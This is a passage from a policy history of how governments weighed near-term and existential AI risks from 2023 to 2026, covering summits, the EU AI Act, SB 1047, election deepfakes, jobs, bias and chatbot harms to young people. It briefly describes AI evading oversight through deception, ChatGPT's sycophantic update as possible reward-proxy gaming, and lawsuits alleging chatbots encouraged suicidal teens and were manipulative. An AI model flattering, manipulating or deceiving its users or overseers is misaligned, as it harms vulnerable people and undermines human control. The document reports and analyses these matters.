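Five months after the extinction statement, the US government tried to address both kinds of risk in one order. In *Executive Order 14110*, Biden (2023) warned that irresponsible use of AI could worsen "fraud, discrimination, bias, and disinformation", push workers out of jobs, stifle competition and endanger national security. He gave federal agencies eight principles to follow. The first, on safety and security, stressed dangers in biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Others protected workers, consumers and privacy, and in one he refused to tolerate AI that disadvantaged people "already too often denied equal opportunity and justice".

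Biden included loss of control in a definition that covered large general-purpose models that were good at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. His examples of these tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and using deception to evade "human control or oversight".

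Biden also had officials look for supposedly long-term dangers in models they expected soon. He told the Department of Energy to build tools for assessing "near-term extrapolations of AI systems' capabilities", including whether models could help create nuclear, biological or chemical threats. His definition of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, covered discriminatory output as well as unforeseen behaviour. Brauner and Chan had made a similar argument for audits two months earlier.

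### The Bletchley summit

Britain held the first global AI Safety Summit two days later, on 1 and 2 November 2023, at Bletchley Park. The organisers began with a broad definition of AI safety, which included preventing physical, psychological or economic harm at any scale from one person to the whole world. They then chose to concentrate on misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems.

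The UK government programme had four roundtables on risk. Three dealt with misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, and loss of control. The fourth covered election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality together.

The organisers explained this choice in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the event. They thought misinformation, bias and mass automation were "best addressed by the existing international processes" and by each country's own policies, though they did not want to minimise these risks. They pointed to work at the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) and the G7's Hiroshima process. The summit would have only about 100 participants, and they wanted it to complement that work instead of repeating it.

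This division of labour was reasonable in principle, but nine of the countries at Bletchley were not represented in the G7, the OECD or GPAI, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The nine included China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. Leaving bias to those bodies therefore meant that these countries had no seat at the meetings where it would be discussed.

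More than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners had already protested in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes their complaint that the summit was "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems built by companies that wanted to shape the rules. They wrote that for millions of people the harms were "felt in the here and now", such as when an algorithm fires a worker or a lender unfairly profiles someone by postcode. The signatories included Amnesty International and trade union confederations representing tens of millions of workers.

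The letter objected to both the agenda and the guest list. The objection to the guest list holds up even if the organisers chose the right subjects, because workers have as much at stake in a biological attack as technology executives do. The signatories also argued that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", but they did not explain how rules on lending would help anyone control a more advanced system.

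The two sides may have been closer than the letter suggests. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, reported more agreement than disagreement between the summit and the fringe events around it. Many fringe speakers thought the dangers from frontier systems (the most capable ones) and from current systems were both important. Some still claimed that technology companies had driven the government's narrow focus in order to control the conversation about regulation.

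### How "existential" changed its meaning

The US vice president gave a speech in London on the summit's opening day, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023). She began with AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons, which she said people often called existential threats, then turned to harms that "to many people, also feel existential". If a faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his healthcare plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and about the family of a young father wrongly jailed because of biased facial recognition. She also asked whether a flood of false information was existential for democracy.

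Harris used "existential" more broadly than researchers do. Losing a healthcare plan can ruin or even end one person's life, but researchers don't use the word for harm to one person. Her opening examples were also milder than the usual ones. A bioweapon that endangered millions would not necessarily threaten the species, and she did not mention losing control of AI. But her conclusion that governments should address the "full spectrum of AI risk" doesn't depend on this use of the word, because a government can have a duty to protect both individuals and the species without calling both dangers existential.

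The wider meaning also appears in the summit's official record, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which summarises the roundtables. The group on society called AI's effects "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The group on loss of control discussed existential risk in the usual sense, and concluded that current models posed no such risk but that there was too little evidence to rule it out for future ones. It also suggested that governments might consider "even a pause" in some aspects of frontier development, seven months after the Future of Life Institute had asked for one.

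The UK government, as chair, toned down the warning about democracy in its summary. It described misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability as "particularly pressing", and reported "suggestions" that societal risks might pose an "urgent" threat.

The 28 countries and the European Union that attended had agreed on a joint text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). One paragraph covers fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content, and calls all these issues "critically important". The next says frontier models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and calls understanding these risks "especially urgent". The commitments differed more than the wording. The countries welcomed other bodies' efforts on everyday harms, but for frontier risk they set their own agenda of shared research, safety testing and further summits.

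At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leaders made innovation and inclusion official goals alongside safety. Sixteen AI companies at the summit promised to publish plans for managing severe risks from their most capable models.

### The European Union's two sets of rules

EU legislators reached a deal on the AI Act in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit. The European Commission's original proposal, published in 2021 before ChatGPT, classified AI systems by their use. Legislators kept this approach and added duties for general-purpose models, which have no single use.

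| Category | Examples | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Social scoring, most emotion recognition at work | Nobody may sell or use them |
| High-risk uses | Hiring, credit scoring, policing | Providers must manage risks, check their data and allow human oversight |
| Uses that need disclosure | Chatbots, deepfakes | People must be told that AI is involved |
| General-purpose models | The models behind most chatbots | Developers must document them and respect copyright |
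| General-purpose models with systemic risk | The most capable models | Developers must also test for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The Act's rules for uses of AI cover biased hiring software, even if the software needs little computing power. The risk that a model might help someone make a bioweapon falls under the rules for models, which apply regardless of what the developer intended the model to do.

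The EU Act's term "systemic risk" covers more than long-term risks. The Act's introductory text gives examples that include biological weapons and models that copy themselves, but also disinformation and harmful discrimination. For loss of control, it borrows a phrase from the Bletchley Declaration, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The voluntary code of practice that followed in July 2025 is narrower, requiring signatories to assess four systemic risks in every case: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

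Under the EU's AI Act, rules aimed at longer-term risks such as rogue AI were due to apply before most rules on present-day harms such as biased hiring software. The Act's outright bans came first, in February 2025. Duties for the most capable models began to apply that August, a year before the date set for most high-risk uses, including hiring. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for those uses, to December 2027 at the latest.

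### The Lords ask for a rebalance

In Britain, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee took evidence from 41 expert witnesses and published *Large language models and generative AI* in February 2024. The committee wrote that the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". It called fears of existential risk "exaggerated" and said they "must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities".

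The committee sorted the risks into four groups and attached rough odds to the most severe:

- Near-term security risks, from cyberattacks, terrorism, child sexual abuse material and disinformation.
- Catastrophic risks, with impacts such as more than 1,000 deaths or £10 billion in damage. The committee thought these unlikely within three years but could not rule them out.
- Existential risks, which it thought almost certain not to occur within three years and highly unlikely within ten.
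- Societal risks, such as bias, discrimination and loss of privacy.

The evidence for the ten-year judgement was thin. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at Cohere, saw no strong existential risk from language models. Stuart Russell told the committee that current systems could not make and carry out long-term plans, but he could not say with any certainty that fixing this would take more than 20 years. The committee also cited survey estimates of a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035. This evidence is consistent with "highly unlikely within ten years" but hardly supports "exaggerated". By November 2026 the World Internet Conference was defining AI agents as systems that plan and execute multi-step tasks with relatively little human intervention, so AI had at least begun to gain the abilities Russell had described as missing.

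The committee found that there were no agreed warning signs for a catastrophe, called this an "intelligence blind spot", and wanted mandatory safety tests for the most dangerous models. It also asked the UK's AI Safety Institute, which the government had founded around the time of Bletchley, to work on bias and other societal risks. An official had assured members that the institute would examine "societal harms".

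But the committee's first priority was economic. It said that concern about existential risk must not keep the government from "capitalising on opportunities and addressing more limited immediate risks". In this version of the distraction argument, talk of extinction distracted from growth as well as from immediate risks.

### The fight over SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), passed in late August, went further than any of the international declarations because it would have imposed legal duties on developers to prevent catastrophe. It initially covered new models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to publish a safety plan, build in the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical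 harm".

The main kinds of critical harm were:

- Mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
- The same level of harm from a model acting with limited human oversight, if its conduct would be a serious enough crime when a person did it.

Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, criticized the bill's priorities in a letter released by the House Science Committee Democrats. She wrote that the bill seemed "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" while largely ignoring demonstrable risks such as misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes and job losses. She was right that discrimination was outside its scope. But "existential" is the wrong word for a threshold of $500 million in damage, which a bad enough cyberattack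 on a power company might reach. Her technical objection was stronger, because the bill would have made developers rely on standard tests for critical harm that nobody had developed yet.

Other Democrats sided with Lofgren. Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", according to KQED. Its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, replied that he was only asking laboratories to do the safety testing they had repeatedly promised in public.

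Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, which dealt almost entirely with severe dangers from future models. Sixteen months earlier, OpenAI's Sam Altman had asked senators for licences and safety tests for powerful models. Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported the bill. The opposition counts against the suspicion that the industry prefers rules about distant dangers, at least for these three companies, which welcomed binding rules on catastrophe no more than other binding rules.

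Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, praised other bills for dealing with "current, rapidly evolving risks", including deepfakes, threats to privacy and disruption at work. He had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days. He gave three main reasons for rejecting this one:

- It covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, so it could give the public "a false sense of security".
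- It ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.
- It was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do and how fast they were improving.

Newsom was sorting risks here more by how certain they were than by when they might occur. He wrote of "actual threats", "real threats" and "demonstrable risks", but he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His first reason supports a broader bill, and his second mostly describes a different bill. The way a model is used is a good indication of whether it will discriminate, but not of whether a stranger can get it to help with a bioweapon. The EU had avoided choosing between regulating uses and regulating models by doing both.

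Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for doing too little and for going too far. In a statement from his office, he said the veto left companies that wanted to build extremely powerful AI with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". The episode fits poorly with the distraction hypothesis, because in one session California's legislators passed a bill on catastrophe and more than a dozen on present harms, and only the catastrophe bill failed to become law.

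Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53. Wiener's office said it would turn companies' voluntary safety commitments into legal duties. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. It requires the largest developers to publish how they plan to manage catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents, but it omits the vetoed bill's shutdown and outside audit requirements.

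### The turn of 2025

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* records. Three days later the White House ordered an immediate review of all policies and regulations that had followed from it. Biden's order had covered both civil rights protections and the testing of dangerous models, so the revocation removed the basis for both.

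The next international summit took place in Paris in February 2025. France called it the AI Action Summit, dropping the word "safety", and gave more space to investment, jobs and the environment. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the audience that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead of AI safety. He said the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

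Vance also borrowed an argument from critics of extinction talk, saying that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, people should ask whether it will benefit the public or the company. Lazar and colleagues had raised much the same worry in 2023, but they wanted governments to act on present harms instead. Vance wanted lighter regulation in general and criticised European rules on privacy and online content. The only bias he promised to fight was ideological bias in AI systems.

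About 60 countries signed the Paris declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address national security.

Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A year earlier, the Lords had divided near-term dangers into security risks and societal risks and asked the institute to deal with both, but ministers kept only the security risks. In June the United States also dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute, which Harris had announced in London, and called it the Center for AI Standards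 and Innovation.

The shift in policy set back both AI ethics and AI safety researchers, though not equally. Ethics researchers saw Britain's AI Security Institute drop bias from its remit and the US government abandon its commitment to civil rights in AI. The international summits removed "safety" from their name, diplomacy on AI safety lost much of its momentum, and the US revoked its order on testing. But the British institute kept studying loss of control, a main concern of safety researchers, which ministers could describe as a security matter more easily than they could bias.

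Governments talked less about extinction in 2025, but their attention went mainly to growth, investment and national security. That should discourage anyone who expected present harms to get more attention as a result. The change of American president explains much of this shift, so the year doesn't clearly show what happens when extinction leaves the agenda.

### Side by side in 2026

India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and named it the AI Impact Summit. The organisers chose people, planet and progress as its themes and set up seven working groups. One dealt with safe and trusted AI, while others covered skills, inclusion, science and wider access to computing power. This agenda shifted the main concern to poorer countries missing out on AI's benefits.

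The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which grew out of a decision at Bletchley, came out shortly before the summit. Its writers, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, avoided sorting risks into near and distant ones. They used three groups based on how harm comes about:

- Malicious use, from scams to biological weapons.
- Malfunctions, from unreliable answers to loss of control.
- Systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions.

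Each group therefore contains harms of very different sizes. Malfunctions, for example, include both a chatbot that invents a legal case and a system that escapes its operators' control, which is close to Brauner and Chan's point that the two share a cause. But grouping by cause did not guarantee every present harm its own section. The January 2025 edition had a separate section on bias, and the 2026 edition did not.

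In November, the World Internet Conference kept more of the old division between short-term and long-term risks. Its contributors named crime, unreliable information and failures of critical systems as the "most pressing real-world concerns". For catastrophic and existential risks, they recommended "forward-looking assessment" because people understand too little about what could trigger them. The contributors did not represent governments, but one of the project's two leaders, Zeng Yi, had chaired the Bletchley roundtable on leaps in capability. The other, Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, had called the division a mistake in 2019.

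They also examined how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. This is a weakness whichever risks a government puts first, because officials need reports of failures such as biased decisions and AI systems exceeding their limits.

American federal policy drew a sharper line between security risks and discrimination than British policy did. Trump's action plan of July 2025 called for testing the most capable models for national security dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also recommended removing references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's framework for managing AI risks. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in the order he singled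 out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination for criticism. States continued to act on severe risks, and in November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its safeguards.

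## Short-term predictions compared with what happened

Politicians who put short-term risks first often say that these risks are known, as Governor Newsom did when he vetoed SB 1047. Events since ChatGPT's release support this claim for biased software, but much less for election misinformation or job loss. The lawsuits over chatbots and young people's suicides concern a harm that hardly anyone was discussing in 2022.

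### Election misinformation

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk for the next two years, when almost three billion people were due to vote. The Forum's *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024) warned that false information might "radically disrupt electoral processes" and set off civil unrest, and that generative AI magnified the danger. According to Commercial Risk's *AI-driven disinformation tops WEF's global risk list as elections loom*, the ranking came from a survey of 1,400 risk experts, policymakers and industry leaders in September 2023. It therefore measured what they feared less than a year after ChatGPT came out.

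In the same ranking, a separate entry for other bad outcomes of AI, including mass job loss, bias and cyberattacks, came 29th over two years but sixth over ten. The respondents apparently expected several of the harms usually called "short-term" to become serious only in the longer term.

Later that month, up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden told them not to vote. PolitiFact reported that the man who made the recording said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to an atomic bomb that could change how people voted, according to Tech Policy Press.

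The evidence from 2024 was much less dramatic. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, a California candidate who had lost his voice openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. For the other 39, they estimated that making similar content without AI would have cost at most a few hundred dollars. They also cited a count of known falsehoods about the American election, in which "cheap fakes", such as a slowed-down video that made Kamala Harris seem to slur her words, were seven times as common as AI-generated content.

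Kapoor and Narayanan explained this with supply and demand. AI makes false content cheaper to produce but not to distribute, and the people most likely to believe it already agree with its message. They had predicted before the elections that there would be no AI "misinformation apocalypse", so they had a forecast to defend. A database of known cases also misses any fake good enough to escape notice. But the two falsehoods PolitiFact singled out from the weeks before the American vote, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief, didn't depend on AI either.

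Another explanation comes from *Generative Propaganda* (2025), which found that influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, because deception carried legal risks and could damage their reputations. If so, better technology alone would not produce the widespread deception that people had predicted.

The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no significant evidence that AI had changed election results, according to Tech Policy Press. This finding does not rule out an effect. Brookings, an American think tank, said that the pre-election alarm rested on very little evidence, but that researchers studying AI's effect on elections were "still working in the dark".

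One of the better measurements comes from Canada's federal election of April 2025. For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) ran a detector on 187,778 posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit over six days around the vote. It flagged 5.9% of the images as AI-generated. On X, these images received only 0.5% of all views, and the politically harmful ones received 0.1%. But realistic images that imitated news photographs, though rare, drew more views than most other political fakes. The detector missed about a fifth of the fakes in a test, so the true share of AI-generated images was probably a little higher. The study did not cover video or audio.

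AI was far more visible in the American midterms of November 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, estimated that campaigns and their supporters had spent at least $187 million on ads made at least partly with AI. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that this was more than 3,000 times the project's figure for 2024, though the exact multiple means little because the 2024 figure was less than $50,000. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that its researchers undercount these ads because they find them through news reports, disclaimers and their own viewing. But no plausible undercount in 2024 could account for most of the rise.

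*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of the AI ads the project had found by 11 October carried no disclosure. In one, Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, showed a fabricated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon.

Strategists from both parties thought the ads had not been decisive, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. But candidates lose for many reasons, and strategists' impressions don't measure the ads' effect. Ads on Paxton's side used AI in both the primary he won and the general election he lost, so his results could support either view of whether the ads were decisive.

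Campaigns also used AI in less conspicuous ways. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) applied detection software to the websites, emails and X posts of 12,977 American candidates from 2023 to 2025. Detectable AI content rose significantly, often without disclosure, and challengers produced more of it than incumbents. Twenty-six states had passed laws that restricted deceptive AI election content or required labels on it, but candidates there did not use measurably less AI overall. This is a poor test of the laws because most of them cover only deceptive content, while the study counted all AI content.

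By then, public debate had moved away from the fear that a single deepfake would swing an election. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, worried that voters would decide they could not believe anything, which could do damage without changing anyone's vote. Others worried about chatbots. In tests between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center, a New York policy institute, found that popular chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories but mostly could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had generated themselves. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) described those tests and an Iranian operation that OpenAI had detected. The operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters, then tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets, some of which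 published them. Those outlets supplied an audience, which partly answers Kapoor and Narayanan's point about distribution.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that alarm about a short-term risk, AI misinformation, could be a distraction. They thought the alarm might be comforting because it turned the decline of journalism and trust into a technical problem with a technical solution. Critics usually accuse people who talk about extinction of distracting the public.

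### Jobs

The best-known job forecasts of 2023 estimated how much work AI could affect, not how many people would lose their jobs. In March of that year, economists at Goldman Sachs wrote that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. Researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania estimated that about 80% of American workers could see language models affect at least a tenth of their tasks. Researchers get such figures by dividing occupations into tasks and judging which ones AI could do or speed up. An employer whose staff work faster might dismiss some of them or take on more work.

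The heads of AI companies made bolder predictions in 2025. In May, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In July, Sam Altman said at a Federal Reserve event that some kinds of work, such as customer support, would disappear altogether. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei had said. All three men sell AI or the chips it runs on, so their commercial interests don't help much in deciding which of them to believe.

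Amodei's forecast can at least be checked, because it specifies a group, a size and a period. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on that group in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using records from the American payroll company ADP. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026, all at firms that were in the data for the whole period. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, using the task ratings by OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania, and compared employment before and after ChatGPT's release.

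The study found no evidence of widespread job displacement. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% from November 2022 to June 2026, and by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three.

These two numbers produce the study's headline figure of 19%. If each group of young workers had started with 100 people, the exposed group would now have 89, which is 19% fewer than the 110 in the less exposed group. The figure measures the gap between the two groups, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Most of the gap came from employers hiring fewer young people, rather than from more of them leaving or being dismissed. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

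By the simpler comparison, the gap has also widened, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Earlier versions of the study led with declines of 13% and then 16%, but those figures aren't directly comparable because they came from a statistical model that adjusted for shocks to individual firms.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and give three reasons for caution. More and less exposed occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and their sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations.

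Fortune (2026) reported that critics, including economists at Google, objected as soon as the original version appeared in August 2025. Iscenko and Millet (2026) accepted that young people in these fields were struggling but called the AI explanation flawed. One rival explanation is that higher interest rates made employers cut back on hiring. This has become less convincing because the gap continued to widen long after rates peaked. Interest rates also would not explain why declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them. Education is harder to rule out as an explanation, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge, because AI may be affecting exactly the work that new graduates used to do.

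Other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total employment. In November, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was hurting young workers there.

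None of the three studies found mass displacement, but they differ over whether young people in exposed jobs are doing worse than other young people and, if so, whether AI is the reason. The Canadian result does not refute the American one, because the effect could be smaller in a country where companies adopt AI more slowly.

Amodei seems to have been right about which workers to watch, but by June 2026 employment had not fallen nearly as much as he described. His five-year forecast runs until May 2030, and because AI systems are improving rapidly, it could look wrong for several years before coming true. The debate has moved from how many tasks AI could do to whether companies will still train beginners. If they stop, a shortage of experienced workers might not appear for a decade, which would make it a long-term effect of a short-term risk.

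### Bias in hiring and policing

Bias best fits the idea of a known risk, since researchers had documented it years before ChatGPT. Critics who warned in 2023 that AI would discriminate were mostly describing things that had already happened. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruitment tool because it marked down women's applications. The same year, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial software for identifying a person's sex from a photograph was wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

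Language models can also treat job applicants differently because of race or sex. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington gave three models real CVs with the names changed. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of tests and names associated with women in only 11%. But in 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested several leading models with more realistic instructions, including details about the employer, and found that they favoured black and female applicants, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. Which group a model disadvantages may depend on the model and the instructions.

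In the largest American court case, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants, after companies using it rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He alleged discrimination by race, age and disability. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed him to pursue the age claim together with other applicants over 40. That group could be very large, because Workday told the court that employers using its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications during the period covered by the case. The judge did not rule that the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does.

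Officials may miss problems even where a law requires checks. New York City has required employers to commission bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that city officials had looked at 32 companies and found one that seemed to be breaking the law. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

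*The Washington Post* reported in January 2025 that American police had wrongly arrested at least eight people after facial recognition software matched them to a suspect. In many of these cases, officers had skipped basic checks, such as confirming an alibi. The count is small for a large country, and includes only cases that became public. In December 2025 the British government published tests of the software that police use to search their national database of photographs. At one setting, it wrongly returned a match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. These tests measured error rates directly, so they give better evidence of how much the errors differ by race.

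Bias did not become a growing political priority, even as more evidence of it became available. The American government turned against rules on algorithmic discrimination in 2025, and Britain removed bias from its AI institute's remit.

### Chatbots and young people's mental health

Early coverage of ChatGPT raised concerns that pupils would use it to cheat, but gave far less attention to whether they might confide in it. The World Economic Forum's January 2024 summary mentioned false information, unemployment, weapons, cyberattacks and bias among AI's possible harms, but not emotional harm to its users.

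Researchers at DeepMind warned in 2021 that users might trust a chatbot too much if it seemed human. In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had died by suicide after weeks of conversations with a chatbot about climate change, and that his widow blamed the chatbot. Neither had much effect on the wider debate, which soon turned to the pause letter and the risk of human extinction.

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her case go ahead and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others.

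The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In November, seven more lawsuits, four of them over suicides, accused OpenAI of releasing a product it knew was dangerously flattering and manipulative.

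Garcia and Raine's father both testified in September 2025 to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, who had asked Altman about voter manipulation two years earlier. The following month, California passed a law that requires companion chatbot operators to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. OpenAI introduced parental controls, and Character.AI stopped allowing open-ended conversations for users under 18.

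Scientific evidence about the cause is much weaker than the public reaction might suggest. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This means that very many people in distress talk to ChatGPT, but the estimate doesn't establish whether doing so helps them, harms them or makes no difference.

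In March 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI published a four-week trial with 981 adults. People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But lonely people may also choose to use chatbots more, and the trial did not include children. A legal settlement does not establish the cause of a death either, because companies settle for many reasons.

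The evidence is better for one possible mechanism. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after users complained that it agreed with almost everything they said. The company explained that it had given too much weight to users' immediate approval in training. AI safety researchers, usually thinking of more advanced AI, had long warned that a system might maximize the measure its developers chose instead of doing what they wanted. A chatbot that learns to please a troubled teenager could be an early example, and it harms the sort of person that critics of extinction talk wanted the public to notice.

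### What companies told their investors

UK company reports show how quickly businesses came to describe AI as a risk. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify mentions of AI in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 listed companies. The table gives the share of each year's reports that contained each kind of mention.

| Statement | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
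|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any risk from AI | 2.8% | 4.8% | 9.8% | 30.4% | 41.2% |
| AI misinformation, including deepfakes | 0.1% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 7.3% | 10.4% |
| Effects of AI on the workforce | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 4.5% | 8.5% |
| Substantive discussion of an AI risk | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 4.3% |

Company reports almost never mentioned misinformation or workforce risks in 2020, and still rarely did in 2023. Mentions began to climb quickly in 2024, the first full reporting cycle after ChatGPT's release, but companies still wrote more often about competition (27.4% of reports in 2025) and cybersecurity (25.7%). Mentions of misinformation kept rising even after studies had found that it had little effect on the 2024 elections. This may be reasonable, since a deepfake of a chief executive could harm a company even if misinformation has little effect on elections.

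The categories are rough. The model's labels for types of risk often differed from those of the one person who checked a sample of passages, partly because the model applied more labels. The bottom row is also a reason to read the others cautiously, since only about a tenth of the reports that mentioned AI risk in 2025 discussed it substantively. Jaworski and Sutton counted a discussion as substantive only if it explained how a harm might occur and gave concrete details, such as controls or measurable targets. Companies may have been copying a fashionable warning, or avoiding details that could frighten investors or help someone sue them.

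Only four of the reports described an incident in which AI had caused harm. The scheme had no separate category for harm to users' mental health, and when the researchers let the model generate its own labels for 96 passages, no theme fell outside the existing ten. Like most experts and journalists in 2022, the companies wrote about harms that people had already named.

The term "short-term" covers a harm that researchers had documented before ChatGPT, predictions they still dispute, and a harm that public debate largely failed to foresee. A politician who wants to act only on proven dangers would have a strong case for starting with biased software, but would also have to treat mass unemployment as speculative.

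## How scholars tried to bridge or replace the distinction

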